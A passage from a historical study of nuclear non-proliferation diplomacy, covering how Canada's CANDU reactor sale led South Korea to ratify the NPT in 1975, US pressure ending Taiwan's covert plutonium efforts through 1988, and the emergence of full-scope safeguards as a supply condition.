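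On 10 June the Canadian ambassador in Seoul, Stiles, brought new terms. Canada wanted to make it legally certain that South Korea could not use plutonium from Canadian reactors in an explosive. Its controls would cover the plutonium in the used fuel and all later generations of nuclear material made from it. Stiles added informally that if South Korea refused, Canada would find it difficult to conclude the agreement or lend the estimated C$570 million for the reactors.

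South Korea's atomic energy research institute objected, calling the demand for control over later generations unprecedented, and asked the government at least to exclude research equipment from the agreement. The science ministry supported the institute. The foreign ministry wanted to accept the terms unchanged because it saw no other way to get the reactor and the loan. It argued that Canada was asking the same of its other customers, and that South Korea could still reprocess for peaceful purposes if both governments agreed in writing. Jang considers this last argument wishful thinking. The objectors gave way in early July, for reasons that are unclear from the files, and the South Korean cabinet approved the agreement on 19 July.

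In these talks Canada demanded control only over its own exports and what South Korea made with them, and it got these terms in less than six weeks. It had not yet asked South Korea to join the treaty.

Canada then hesitated over the sale. In July American newspapers described South Korea as a country that might build a bomb, and in August the Canadian press began to attack the sale and point out that South Korea had not ratified the treaty. South Korea's defence minister made things worse when he was asked in the National Assembly whether he intended to develop new weapons, including nuclear ones, and replied that his ministry was developing "new weapons". The foreign ministry had to explain that he meant conventional ones. Canadian officials, who had expected cabinet approval by 8 August, now said the cabinet was not meeting because of the holidays.

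On 13 November the Canadian cabinet received a review of nuclear policy written by officials. They thought that some people in the South Korean government might be pressing for civilian nuclear plants to obtain an early weapons option. They suggested that ministers consider telling AECL to break off the negotiations, despite the embarrassment.

### From a hint to an ultimatum

Two days later the South Korean foreign minister, Kim Dong-jo, met his Canadian counterpart, Allan MacEachen, in Ottawa. Kim said that his country was under American nuclear protection and had neither the time nor the energy for a bomb. He added that no country in his part of the world had ratified the treaty. But he said he "might" ask his government to ratify it if Canada made this a precondition for selling a CANDU reactor.

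Kim was probably responding to something he had heard. According to O'Mahoney, Gordon Longmuir, the first secretary at the Canadian embassy in Seoul, had told the American ambassador on 13 November that pressing South Korea to ratify was one of the options before the Canadian cabinet. Even so, Kim had told Canada that South Korea might ratify before Canada had made ratification a condition of the sale.

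The Canadian cabinet did not take up the offer at first. When ministers discussed the sale on 12 December, they worried that if they pushed too hard, the United States would get the order. Some also doubted that the treaty would hold a member to its promises. They confirmed that Canada would sell the reactor once the two countries had signed the cooperation agreement. On 19 December, they added South Korean ratification as a second condition. MacEachen told his colleagues that South Korea might be prepared to ratify, and they agreed that Canada should at least press for it. They thought it was too late to reverse the sale. If so, the threat they were about to make was partly a bluff, although the South Koreans could not have known this.

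MacEachen wrote to Kim on 6 January 1975, and historians disagree about whether his letter made the reactor sale conditional on ratification. In Jang's account, MacEachen told Kim that Canada had decided to supply a CANDU and asked again about South Korea's position on the treaty. The historian Lyong Choi, in a 2014 article, argues that MacEachen clearly stated that Canada would export the reactor only if South Korea ratified, and O'Mahoney adopts this reading. Jang dates the ultimatum to 20 January, when Stiles told Kim that Canada would reconsider the sale if South Korea refused to ratify. Jang cites a South Korean briefing paper for the letter and complains that Choi's references lead only to a microfilm reel containing hundreds of documents.

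A detail in O'Mahoney's account supports the view that Seoul already took the letter seriously. In mid-January South Korea's mission to the IAEA suddenly began asking about safeguards under the treaty and about attending the coming review conference. Before then, the American ambassador to the agency had got "little more than blank stare" whenever he mentioned the treaty to the mission. If these questions came before 20 January, South Korean officials did not need Stiles's visit to see where Canada was heading. The disagreement matters little for explaining ratification, because on either reading the pressure came from Canada and preceded the decision.

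On 20 January Stiles also said that the Canadian cabinet had not approved the sale of the NRX, but that Canada would be willing to discuss it once South Korea had ratified. South Korean officials took this more seriously than Jang, who thinks it was probably an empty promise because a month earlier the Canadian energy minister had publicly committed the government to the strictest safeguards it could get.

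The foreign ministry cabled its ambassador in Ottawa the same day to say that the government was considering ratification and that he should keep this secret. On 23 January ministers and senior officials met to decide what to recommend to Park. The trade ministry doubted that borrowing from Canada to build reactors made economic sense. The foreign ministry replied that backing out would damage relations with Canada and might make other countries more suspicious of South Korea's nuclear plans. The meeting agreed on three recommendations:

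1. South Korea should build two heavy-water reactors, the CANDU and the NRX.
2. If Canada would not supply both, South Korea should suspend the purchase and invite international bids for other types of reactor.
3. It should take steps to ratify the treaty and conclude the agreement with Canada whether or not the heavy-water project went ahead.

The third recommendation counts against the claim that South Korea ratified simply to get the reactors, because the officials were prepared to ratify even without them. Perhaps they thought that a country outside the treaty would now have trouble with any supplier, and that refusing to ratify would draw attention to what Park was doing. But they had met because of Canada's demand, and the foreign ministry had been discussing ratification with other ministries only since Kim's visit to Ottawa. Canada's condition is still the best explanation of why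 the decision came in early 1975, though it may not be the only reason South Korea decided to ratify.

The prime minister approved the recommendations in February. On 7 March Park agreed to submit the treaty to a special session of the National Assembly opening on 11 March. Under the 1972 constitution he appointed a third of the Assembly's members, and many of the others belonged to his party. The Assembly approved the treaty on 19 March without substantial debate, and South Korea deposited its ratification in Washington on 23 April.

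### Did Washington force the decision?

The usual argument that American pressure led South Korea to ratify the treaty rests on timing. In March 1975 members of Congress tried to hold up an Export-Import Bank loan for Kori-2, South Korea's second American-built power reactor, and the National Assembly ratified the treaty a few days later. O'Mahoney quotes the political scientist Daniel Drezner, who wrote that the South Korean parliament approved the treaty promptly after Congress made its threat. Senator Adlai Stevenson III introduced a resolution on 7 March, Representative Thomas Rees introduced one in the House on 10 March, and both went to committee. Several other scholars mistakenly say that Congress passed a joint resolution on 10 March.

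| 1975 | South Korea and Canada | United States |
|---|---|---|
| 20 January | Stiles warns that Canada will reconsider the CANDU sale | |
| 23 January | South Korean officials recommend ratification | |
| 24 January | | State Department tells Canada it has set no such condition |
| February | Prime minister approves | |
| 26 February | Longmuir tells the American embassy that Seoul has decided to ratify | Ambassador Richard Sneider urges ratification |
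| 4 March | | State Department tells the embassy it will encourage ratification |
| 7 March | Park approves | Senate resolution introduced |
| 10 March | | House resolution introduced |
| 19 March | National Assembly approves the treaty | |

Seoul was fourteen hours ahead of Washington, so 7 March ended there at 10 a.m. Washington time. Park had therefore given his approval by the morning of the day Stevenson introduced his resolution. His prime minister had approved weeks earlier.

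Many accounts also overstate what the resolutions called for. According to Jang, Stevenson wanted only to defer the Kori-2 loan. After the Indian test, Congress had asked the president for two reports on nuclear exports and safeguards, due by April 1975, and some members did not want to approve any reactor loan before reading them. The Kori-2 loan happened to be the first to reach Congress under its new review procedures. O'Mahoney, who agrees with Jang that Canada caused the ratification, still writes that Congress made the loan conditional on it.

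In late January Canadian diplomats in Washington asked whether the United States was also pressing South Korea to ratify. American officials replied that they had often told Seoul they hoped for the widest possible membership in the treaty, but had not made ratification a condition of any of their dealings with it. On 7 March the State Department told its embassy in Seoul that approval of the Kori-2 loan did not depend on ratification, though it would be highly desirable if the bank could tell the Senate's banking committee that South Korea intended to ratify soon.

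There is a better case for American influence than the one based on the resolutions. South Korea depended on the United States for its defence, its first reactor and the reactor's fuel, so it had to consider American wishes even when no threat came with them. American officials also knew about the weapons programme during the Canadian talks. Burr includes a November 1974 report to Kissinger which said that Park had told scientists to build bombs by 1977, and which called for early cooperation with other suppliers and some use of American political leverage. That month Sneider suggested that Washington use its influence to keep Canada from selling the NRX. Choi and Lee say that Canada broke off the NRX talks at American request, and that the two governments together pressed South Korea to ratify. In his earlier article, Choi argues that South Korean leaders believed American worries lay behind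 MacEachen's letter. If he is right, Canada's threat may have had some of the force of an American one, whether or not Washington was involved.

On 26 February Longmuir told the American embassy that Park had decided to ratify, with cabinet approval to follow in April. But the Assembly had voted by 19 March. Sneider had pressed the acting foreign minister on 26 February, and the Senate's banking committee had already asked the Export-Import Bank whether South Korea's position on the treaty would affect the loan. Either might have persuaded Park to move faster, but I know of no South Korean document showing that it did.

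The evidence of a joint campaign for ratification is thin, however. In early January, American embassy staff in Ottawa knew that Canada was urging South Korea to ratify, but did not think the CANDU sale depended on ratification. Later that month, the Canadians had to ask what the Americans were doing. These gaps would be odd if the two governments were applying pressure together. Choi and Lee themselves accept Jang's point that American influence on the South Korean programme was limited before the summer of 1975. The people nearest to the decision also credited Canada. Longmuir and his colleagues believed Park had acted largely because of the CANDU sale, and in December MacEachen told a parliamentary committee that South Korea had undertaken to ratify "certainly at our suggestion or at our urging".

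South Korea might have ratified later if Canada had not insisted. In July 1974 the American embassy in Seoul expected it to keep delaying until Japan and other neighbours had ratified, and Japan did so only in June 1976, more than a year after South Korea. The embassy's forecast may have been wrong, but it makes the Canadian condition look more important than the American hints to Japan, where officials had already expected ratification fairly soon.

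### Why the treaty was an acceptable price

Park accepted within seven weeks of Stiles's warning, even though his government was trying to build a bomb. Such a government should have a lot to lose by joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so C, in the terms used earlier, should have been too high for any reactor to make up for it.

One reason is that the treaty allowed most of what Park needed to do next. A member may own heavy-water reactors and reprocessing plants and may separate plutonium, as long as the IAEA can inspect the material, but it may not make a weapon. Burr suggests that Park may have expected to prepare quietly while still a member, by producing plutonium and testing the conventional explosives that set off a bomb. He would have had to withdraw under Article X only for the final steps. Burr adds that inspectors would probably have noticed the plutonium, but Park may have thought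 he could bluff his way through.

South Korea also had little to hide from inspectors in 1975. It had nothing like Israel's Dimona reactor, since Park's programme still consisted largely of plans to import equipment. Inspections would begin to matter once the equipment arrived, and it would not arrive unless Park joined the treaty.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the Canadian reactor was worth 60 to Park for its electricity and another 40 as a source of plutonium for a bomb. Joining the treaty had other drawbacks, which reduced the offer's value by 10. He could instead buy an American light-water reactor, worth 65 to him, without joining. If he expected the treaty to stop him from building a bomb, the Canadian offer was worth 50, and he should have bought the American reactor. If he was sure he could evade the treaty, the Canadian offer was worth 90. He would accept Canada's condition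 if he thought he had more than a 37.5 per cent chance of using the plutonium. A buyer like this agrees to join because he doubts that the treaty will stop him, so Park might have refused if Canada had convinced him that it would.

An official in the foreign ministry's treaties office told the American embassy in 1974 that the defence ministry and the South Korean intelligence service opposed ratification. Neither is on Jang's list of those who attended the meeting on 23 January. Most of the people listed were responsible for trade, science, electricity and foreign relations. They had good civilian reasons to want the CANDU, and some may not have known about the weapons programme. Park knew about the programme and approved their advice.

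Refusing to ratify the treaty would also have hurt South Korea's effort to build a bomb. The nuclear programme depended on imports, so suppliers had to believe it was peaceful, and by early 1975 a refusal would have confirmed press reports that the country was seeking a weapon.

### The French contract

In October 1974 the French atomic energy commission agreed to provide South Korea with the technology for a reprocessing plant. South Korea signed a contract for the plant with the French company Saint-Gobain Techniques Nouvelles on 12 April 1975, after the Assembly's vote but before depositing its ratification. The IAEA's board approved a safeguards agreement for the deal in September 1975. Treaty membership did not prevent the sale, and South Korea could now defend it as the lawful project of a member in good standing.

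American officials still wanted to stop the plant. They calculated that it could produce 20 kilograms of plutonium in a year of uninterrupted operation, enough for about three bombs of the type dropped on Nagasaki. When a South Korean official offered to let American inspectors in, Myron Kratzer of the State Department answered that the basic worry was having a plutonium plant in South Korea at all, not whether safeguards worked. *Memorandum From Jan Lodal and David Elliott of the National Security Council*, written that summer by two of Kissinger's staff, predicted that everyone would assume South Korea was working on a bomb and that North Korea would press its allies for a similar plant.

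The United States and Canada first sought control over the used fuel that the French plant would process, which would come from American reactors and, if the sale went through, a Canadian one. The State Department claimed that its existing agreement gave it a veto over reprocessing fuel from the American reactors, and South Korea accepted this interpretation by late August. Canada insisted on a similar right of consent for fuel from the CANDU reactor. Together, these rights would have left the plant with very little fuel that it could lawfully process.

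The United States then asked South Korea to cancel the plant. From August, Sneider could warn that Congress would reject the Kori-2 loan if the project went ahead. A State Department memorandum posted by the National Security Archive put the credits at $249 million and reported that congressional committees saw little prospect of approval unless South Korea cancelled. The threat over the loan was therefore real, but it came five months later than many scholars have dated it, and it was meant to stop a reprocessing plant that the treaty permitted.

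South Korea refused for months. Its officials said the plant was for training and research, and they complained repeatedly about Japan, which was buying a much larger plant from France and had not yet ratified the treaty, while South Korea had. Sneider answered that Japan was not on the border with North Korea, but he reported privately that the difference in treatment "clearly sticks in Korea's craw". The complaint was reasonable given Article IV's promise of nuclear cooperation, and the Americans did not really dispute it. They were worried about South Korea's government and location.

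In October the South Korean ambassador in Washington, Hahm Pyong-choon, conceded that the plutonium figure was "devastating" and that his government might have to cancel if the Americans insisted. Later that month the acting foreign minister, Lho Shing-yong, told Sneider that cancelling was impossible. Kissinger's advisers thought this was partly a bluff and recommended keeping up the pressure. Choi and Lee similarly think Park was willing to give up the programme in exchange for compensation, and was holding out for more, including better security guarantees.

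He could hold out partly because the French had not withdrawn. France's representative at the IAEA had said in June that there was little money in reprocessing sales, and that France would not object to cancelling the sale if South Korea reimbursed the company. But the atomic energy commission still wanted the deal, and President Valéry Giscard d'Estaing did not want a fight at home over dropping it under American pressure. According to Choi and Lee, he asked President Ford to get South Korea to cancel it instead.

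Canada still had not signed the cooperation agreement. South Korea had ratified the treaty to get the CANDU, and Canada now held back the same reactor until South Korea cancelled the French plant. Canada could do this because it had delivered nothing, and South Korea could not easily take back its ratification.

### The end of the contract and of the programme

On 2 December 1975 Kissinger decided to strengthen American opposition by going to the prime minister and, if necessary, to Park himself. South Korea cancelled the French contract early in 1976. The National Security Archive's *Stopping Korea Going Nuclear Part II* (2017) attributes this to the combined efforts of the United States, Canada and France. Their contributions are difficult to separate because South Korea stood to lose the CANDU, the Kori-2 loan, future American nuclear cooperation and possibly much more. Reactor finance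 alone was probably not enough, since South Korea had resisted the threat to the loan from August until at least December, and Park needed American troops more than Kori-2. Cleary's *Persuading Countries to Forgo Nuclear Fuel-Making* (2012) studied this and three similar cases and found that governments were most likely to give up fuel-making plants when they considered their relationship with Washington vital and believed the plant endangered it.

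Canada and South Korea signed their agreement on 26 January 1976, but South Korea never got the NRX reactor. The Canadian scholar Duane Bratt, whom Jang cites, describes this as the most stringent safeguards agreement up to that time. It ruled out all nuclear explosives, including peaceful ones, and required full-scope safeguards. South Korea had already accepted both conditions by joining the treaty, but a separate agreement presumably gave Canada something to rely on if South Korea withdrew from the treaty. The agreement also went beyond the treaty by requiring Canada's consent before South Korea could transfer any Canadian equipment, fuel or technology to another country or reprocess any generation of fuel from a Canadian reactor.

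The weapons programme seems to have outlived the French contract. Choi and Lee date the official decision to end it to January 1976. Jang, citing a CIA report of June 1978, says that South Korea suspended it only in December 1976. In *Park Chung Hee, the CIA, and the Bomb*, Hayes and Moon review the same report and date Park's pursuit of a bomb from 1972 to 1978. The dates may partly reflect different events, since a government can give up a plant and keep its weapons designers at work. O'Mahoney attributes the December suspension to American threats and the programme's lack of technical progress.

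If the programme ended in December 1976, South Korea ran a nuclear weapons programme for about twenty months as a member of the treaty. It did not give up the idea of building a weapon then. In May 1977 President Jimmy Carter ordered the first withdrawals under a plan to remove all American ground troops from South Korea. Park's government responded by expanding its civilian nuclear technology in ways that would also be useful for a weapon.

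## American pressure on Taiwan after it had joined, 1970 to 1988

Taiwan, like South Korea, tried to obtain plutonium after joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but no supplier seems to have made it join. Its government called itself the Republic of China and claimed to be the rightful government of the mainland. The Nuclear Threat Initiative says Taiwan signed the treaty in 1968, and the Fandom wiki article *Taiwan and weapons of mass destruction* says it ratified in 1970. At that time, India had not yet tested a nuclear device, and Nixon had ordered American officials not to press any country to ratify.

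Canada sold Taiwan a research reactor in 1969 without waiting for it to ratify the treaty, though it later withheld a reactor from South Korea until that country ratified. The reactor in Taiwan was subject to inspection under an agreement that took effect on 13 October 1969, reprinted in the IAEA's *The Text of a Safeguards Agreement* (1969). William Burr's commentary in his two published collections of American documents on Taiwan's nuclear programme mentions no supplier that made membership a condition. The United States used its leverage after Taiwan had joined, to hold it to the commitment it had made.

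Why Taiwan joined is less clear. In *Taiwan and Nonproliferation*, Bullard describes what he calls a strange reasoning process. Taipei's leaders held that they represented China, that China had exploded a bomb in 1964, and that the treaty's restrictions on states without nuclear weapons therefore did not apply to them. If they believed this, they gave up almost nothing by joining. But the bomb belonged to the rival government in Beijing, and the argument became untenable in 1971.

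### Inspections after Taiwan lost its seat

On 25 October 1971 the United Nations gave China's seat to the People's Republic, and Taiwan also lost its place in the IAEA. NTI considers that Taiwan ceased to be a party to the NPT, but American officials still wanted it to behave as one. In December 1978 they planned to have Taiwan state, in a confidential assurance attached to a new nuclear cooperation agreement, that it considered itself bound by the treaty.

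Inspections continued because they had never depended on the treaty. According to Taiwan's Nuclear Safety Commission, American inspectors first carried them out under a 1955 cooperation agreement. A three-way agreement between Taipei, Washington and the IAEA then transferred the inspections to the IAEA. The Canadian reactor had its own agreement. These were item safeguards, which did not give inspectors access to every laboratory on the island.

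The arrangement was also fragile. According to *New Archival Evidence on Taiwanese "Nuclear Intentions", 1966-1976* (Burr, 1999), the IAEA came under pressure after 1971 to end even its low-level contacts with Taipei. In August 1973, Abraham Friedman of the US Atomic Energy Commission used this pressure to warn two Taiwanese officials about building a reprocessing plant. He said the plant would need such constant and visible inspection that the agency might have to break off contact altogether, which "could prejudice the entire ROC nuclear power program".

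Taiwan's isolation gave Washington some control over other sellers. When West German firms wanted to work on Taiwanese reactor projects in 1980, the IAEA told Bonn that the exports could come under the three-way agreement. West German diplomats then had to ask the State Department, and American officials wrote the conditions on which the firms could take part. Taiwan therefore could not easily avoid American conditions by turning to another supplier, at least if that supplier cared about safeguards.

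### A bomb programme that needed a plutonium plant

Chiang Kai-shek, Taiwan's president, founded a military research centre, the Chungshan Institute, soon after China's nuclear test in 1964. In 1967 the defence ministry proposed a $140 million weapons plan that included a heavy-water reactor and a plutonium separation plant. Wu Ta-you, Chiang's science adviser, objected that Taiwan was poor and had no uranium, and that the plan would alienate other countries. Taiwan dropped a plan to buy a reactor from the German company Siemens, apparently on his advice, but the military did not give up. Wu later said that Chiang's son, Chiang Ching-kuo, then started a covert programme with the ministry and the institute.

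The Canadian reactor began operating in April 1973 at the Institute for Nuclear Energy Research (INER), which the military controlled. According to the Federation of American Scientists, it was a 40-megawatt heavy-water reactor of the same model as the one that made the plutonium for India's test. In 1972 the CIA estimated that it could produce enough plutonium for two weapons a year. The American embassy learned that Taiwan treated the reactor as a military secret, and remarked that the reactor had no research programme.

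Washington could not easily have stopped this reactor by withholding fuel, because the reactor ran on natural uranium, which Taiwan obtained from South Africa, and INER's fuel plant could make twice as much fuel as it needed. Taiwan's weak point was reprocessing. INER was building a small "hot laboratory" for separating plutonium, but Victor Cheng, the secretary general of Taiwan's Atomic Energy Council, told American officials in 1973 that it would produce only about 300 grams a year. Taipei Times (1999) reports that he gave a figure of about 15 grams. Even at 300 grams a year, producing enough plutonium for one bomb would have taken twenty years or more, if a bomb needed the six or seven kilograms that American officials assumed in South Korea's case. The laboratory was useful mainly for learning how to build a larger one.

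The power programme was much easier to threaten. Taiwan was buying American light-water reactors to reduce its dependence on imported oil, with Export-Import Bank finance that Multinational Monitor (1986) calls "enticing". It eventually ran six power reactors, had no enrichment plant, and got most of its enriched fuel from the United States. American officials could therefore threaten Taiwan's electricity supply to stop its work on plutonium, which came from a different reactor.

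American officials began pressing Taiwan before India's nuclear test of 1974. Late in 1972 a West German diplomat told the State Department that Taiwan was discussing a reprocessing plant with a German firm. In January 1973 the American ambassador in Taipei warned Foreign Minister Shen Chang-huan that such a small plant could jeopardise Taiwan's nuclear power industry and its wider economy. Shen announced on 8 February that Taiwan would not buy it. The firm had already backed out under pressure from the West German foreign ministry, so Taiwan may no longer have been able to buy the plant.

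By October Taiwan was talking to Belgian and French companies instead. A visiting American study team warned that nuclear cooperation was at risk, and Shen replied that his government had "definitely dropped" the idea. William Gleysteen, the embassy's second-in-command, said he could not rule out that some Taiwanese would push the government towards weapons work again.

### The pledge of September 1976

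*U.S. Opposed Taiwanese Bomb during 1970s* (Burr, 2007) follows the next confrontations through embassy cables. In the summer of 1976, American embassies in Europe picked up signs that Taiwan was again negotiating for a reprocessing plant. Rudolph Rometsch, the head of IAEA safeguards, was inspecting INER at the time, and his findings also raised suspicions of secret reprocessing work. In early September the State Department, which thought it had "conclusive evidence" of a secret programme to acquire the technology, demanded that "no reprocessing take place on Taiwan".

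Burr describes no explicit threat in this exchange, though Shen had heard in 1973 what was at stake. On 12 September Taiwan promised it would "henceforth not engage in any activities relating to reprocessing". Chiang Ching-kuo, now premier, repeated the promise to the American ambassador, Leonard Unger, and then made it public.

In October Chiang offered to pay for American scientists to live in Taiwan and work "anywhere in the nuclear field". Unger thought this might look like a lack of confidence in the IAEA, and suggested periodic visits by American experts instead. Less than four months after the pledge, and before the first team arrived, the State Department learned that INER was in touch with a Dutch firm about reprocessing technology.

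### The fuel pond and the closures of 1977

The team came in January 1977. After it explained that Washington was becoming stricter about some kinds of research, INER's leaders "sat in deep silence for several minutes". The team's report convinced Unger that INER was carrying out a decision to acquire the ability to make a nuclear explosive.

The concealed exit from the fuel pond was discovered separately, probably by an IAEA inspector. In March an official whose name the State Department has removed from the cable told a member of the American team in Tokyo about an opening in the research reactor's pond that the agency's safeguards did not cover. Someone could have taken used fuel through it for secret reprocessing. *The Taiwanese Nuclear Case* (Burr, 2007) reports that Taiwanese officials had apparently tried to hide the opening. Nobody had yet found that any fuel was missing.

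On 26 March the State Department sent Unger a much longer list of demands for Chiang, along with a draft of the reply it wanted. Taiwan was to place all its present and future nuclear facilities under its cooperation agreement with the United States, which would close the gaps that item safeguards had left. It was to temporarily shut down the research reactor, transfer its plutonium to the United States, and end all work leading to weapons-usable material, including enrichment and heavy-water production. It was also to avoid anything else the United States judged useful for a nuclear explosive.

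No record of Unger's meeting with Chiang was available when Burr published the documents, so it is uncertain what Unger threatened. Chiang accepted the basic demands in April. Taiwan ended its deal with the Dutch firm, closed the hot laboratory and stopped the reactor. Most of INER's staff were told that the reactor was down for routine maintenance. Scientists from Los Alamos, the American weapons laboratory, scanned every fuel element in the core. The plutonium that Taiwan returned was 200 grams short, which Bullard says could have been lost in processing.

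Cheng wanted to restart the research reactor when he visited Washington in May, but he also came to discuss the licence for Taiwan's first power reactor. The Americans did not offer terms for the restart until December. The U.S. State Department's *The Taiwan Research Reactor* (1977) sets out those terms. Taiwan would ship all the reactor's used fuel, at its own expense, to a place the United States chose. Until then, the IAEA would measure the fuel in the pond, watch workers move it to dry storage and seal each container. The pond could hold no more than about fifty used elements at a time. American inspectors would keep "unlimited access" to every nuclear facility in Taiwan.

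The reactor could run on natural uranium for up to two years while both sides studied converting it to uranium enriched to about 20 per cent. The stated purpose of the conversion was to reduce the risk of proliferation. It would also have made the reactor dependent on enriched fuel, which the United States offered to supply. Taiwan would then have lost the advantage of buying uranium from South Africa.

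### The threat to export licences in 1978

In the summer of 1978 another American team found that a scientist at the Chungshan Institute had been working on enriching uranium with lasers. The institute's director had not wanted the team to visit, and the team could not rule out similar work elsewhere. In September the U.S. State Department demanded an end to the laser work and an assurance that Taiwan would do no enrichment, reprocessing or heavy-water work at home or abroad.

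This time the threat is documented in a declassified cable, quoted by The Diplomat, in which the Carter administration warned that it could not "continue supporting nuclear export licenses" for Taiwan's power programme if suspicions persisted. An American law passed that March had made the threat more credible.

Chiang, by then president, was angrier than Unger had ever seen him. He said the United States should take his word, and that it treated Taiwan "in a fashion which few other countries would tolerate". Within a week he gave the assurance anyway, adding that his government had "no intention whatsoever to develop nuclear weapons or a nuclear device". American officials drew on his reply in a briefing for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the agency that licensed exports. They reported no evidence of a weapons programme but said some of INER's projects needed close scrutiny.

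Three months later the United States gave Taiwan a new reason to want a bomb. On 15 December, the Nautilus Institute recounts, President Carter announced that he would recognise Beijing and let the defence treaty with Taiwan end. At a defence symposium in Taipei soon afterwards, a senior official argued for nuclear weapons and said that "we need not keep the promise strictly and suffer", but others there opposed him. The next American inspection team, in May 1979, found INER's staff highly cooperative. In 1980 the American office in Taipei recommended approving one of INER's requests for nuclear fuel to encourage the institute to work on Taiwan's power stations.

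### The shutdown of 1988

The weapons work resumed or had never quite stopped. According to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Taiwan's Former Nuclear Weapons Program*, a summary of a book by its researchers, General Hau Pei-tsun ordered INER in 1985 to become able to produce nuclear weapons within three to six months, the longest the military thought it could hold out against a Chinese attack. Taiwan was also secretly building a relatively large plutonium plant, breaking its promises of 1976 to 1978.

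Colonel Chang Hsien-yi, INER's deputy director, was telling the CIA about Taiwan's nuclear program. In Taipei Times' *Defector reveals mini-nuke project against China*, he says the agency contacted him in 1982 and he met its officers every two or three months, mostly to discuss what the government was buying. The United States got him and his family out of Taiwan in January 1988. The Diplomat's *Taiwan's 20th Century Brush With a Nuclear Capability* (2019) explains that his information was so specific that Taiwanese intelligence might have identified him as its source.

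Washington then demanded that Taiwan dismantle the plutonium facility, close the Canadian reactor permanently and hand over its heavy water. It also wanted the new president, Lee Teng-hui, to renounce weapons research in writing. The wording of any threat remains unpublished. The Institute for Science and International Security says that if Taiwan had refused, it would have lost its closest ally, fuel for its power reactors and imports that its defence and civilian industries needed.

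Taiwan shut down the reactor in March and returned the heavy water. Fifty trucks filled the unfinished plant with concrete, using most of the island's daily production. The main steps took less than a year, though removing most of the used fuel took longer. American officials who visited INER concluded that Taiwan had not yet separated any plutonium.

### Fuel, protection and informants

Burr thinks the United States could intervene repeatedly because Taiwan depended on it for security. Chiang's 1978 complaint about his country's vulnerability and its "unique relationship" with Washington supports this view, and so does the speed with which Taiwan gave way. A fuel cut-off takes years to shut down a power programme, and in the spring of 1977 Taiwan's first power reactor was not yet licensed. Chiang still accepted sweeping restrictions within weeks, probably because he was worried about more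 than the electricity supply.

Yet the threats in the documents concern nuclear cooperation and export licences, I think for good reason. A threat to abandon Taiwan would have been hard to believe and would have strengthened Taiwan's case for building a bomb. Unger warned that Taiwan's behaviour would depend on how secure it felt. The United States could refuse a reactor licence without leaving the island undefended, and Taiwan would still have seen the refusal as a sign of worse to come.

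The end of the defence treaty does not show whether fuel or protection mattered more to Taiwan, because too much else changed. Taiwan's weapons work continued without the treaty, as one would expect if protection had been the main restraint, but Taiwan gave in again in 1988. By then it had several power reactors to fuel, and it still relied on American arms, which Congress had promised in the Taiwan Relations Act of 1979 to keep providing. The United States supplied both fuel and arms, and Taiwan never had to choose between them.

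Neither kind of pressure made Taiwan's promises reliable, perhaps because Taiwan lost so little by breaking them. Burr's documents record delays and disputes over licences but no cut-off of fuel for the power reactors. In the 1970s, discovery of a secret plutonium project meant stopping it, making another promise and writing off the money already spent. Suppose an undiscovered project was worth 20 to Taiwan and discovery meant a loss of 5. The project was then worth starting if the chance of discovery was below 80 per cent. If discovery had instead meant losing American supply and protection, a loss of 100, the chance would have had to be below about 17 per cent.

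Because the penalties were so light, Washington had to catch nearly everything. Supply terms helped by getting American inspectors into INER and the Chungshan Institute, which IAEA safeguards alone would not have done. But information about where to look and what Taiwan was buying in Europe had to come from West German diplomats, embassies, and people inside the programme. The Institute for Science and International Security says Chang was not yet spying in the 1970s, contrary to many accounts, so the CIA probably had at least one other source.

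Information alone was not enough to make the United States act either. By his own account, Chang had been reporting for more than five years before it closed the programme. Chiang Ching-kuo was dying, and the institute attributes the timing to fear in the Reagan administration that Hau would seize power after Chiang's death and order the bombs built.

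## Full-scope safeguards become a legal condition of supply, 1976 to 1981

When the Carter administration threatened Taiwan's export licences in September 1978, American officials could cite a law. Before that, suppliers had improvised threats for each customer, and customers such as South Korea noticed when others got better terms. A supplier that bargains this way must also decide each time whether to carry out its threat, which its own exporters usually oppose. A general rule deals with both problems if buyers expect the supplier to apply it.

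India's test had also changed what worried American policymakers. GAO's *The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act Of 1978 Should Be Selectively Modified* (1981), an evaluation that Congress had ordered, reports that the United States relied mainly on pledges and inspections before 1974, and afterwards increasingly tried to keep countries from gaining direct access to weapons material. In April 1977 an American government agency estimated that at least 30 countries could explode a nuclear device within ten years of deciding to do so. It would have been hard for Washington to negotiate separately with so many countries.

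### Canada's rule and the London guidelines

Canada was the first supplier to adopt a general rule. Under its policy of December 1976, a non-nuclear-weapon state could buy Canadian nuclear goods only if it had joined the NPT or accepted full-scope safeguards in some other way. According to GAO, Canada began withholding uranium under this policy in 1977. Japan lost deliveries that year even though it had ratified the treaty, so Canada must have been demanding other terms as well.

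Canada applied its standards to the United States too. When the two countries revised their nuclear agreement in 1980, Canada required the United States to get Canadian consent before reprocessing material Canada had supplied. Australia, another uranium exporter with strict rules, did the same. Both also demanded full-scope safeguards, but they accepted the United States' voluntary agreement with the IAEA, which excludes sites of direct importance to national security.

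A uranium exporter that acts alone may lose its customers to other suppliers. If the exporters meeting in London had all required full-scope safeguards, a buyer that refused would have had few other suppliers. The guidelines that the IAEA published for them in February 1978 did not require full-scope safeguards, so a buyer could still keep its other facilities closed to inspectors. As McManus and Marshall explain, the exporters kept the Zangger Committee's trigger list and its requirement of safeguards on the goods sold. They added physical protection and a promise by the buyer not to copy the supplied technology without safeguards. They also agreed to show "restraint" in selling enrichment and reprocessing plants, and to ask that a supplied enrichment plant not produce highly enriched uranium.

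Some exporters clearly stood to lose from a full-scope rule, but it is harder to document who blocked it. West Germany had agreed in 1975 to supply enrichment and reprocessing plants to Brazil, which was outside the treaty. Its nuclear industry was failing to maintain its growth and partly blamed the United States. France was also outside the treaty and had its own export programme. French officials argued that denying technology would push countries to develop their own, and that a government wanting a bomb would build a special plant for it instead of misusing a commercial one. GAO gathered these views for its evaluation, partly through telegrams to American embassies in 1979 and 1980. The views suggest that France and West Germany were the most likely objectors at London, but they do not prove it, because they are complaints about American policy in general.

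Buyers disliked even the weaker guidelines. Many developing countries thought they contradicted the NPT's promise of nuclear cooperation and kept power with the suppliers.

### The American criterion

The U.S. *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of 1978* began in 1975 as a modest plan to reorganise the government's export work. By the time President Carter signed it on 10 March 1978, it covered almost every aspect of nuclear trade. The House had passed it by 411 votes to 0 and the Senate by 88 to 3.

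Some conditions applied immediately to exports of nuclear material and reactors. The goods had to be under item safeguards. The buyer had to protect them physically, could not use them for explosives, and needed American consent to reprocess the fuel or transfer it to others.

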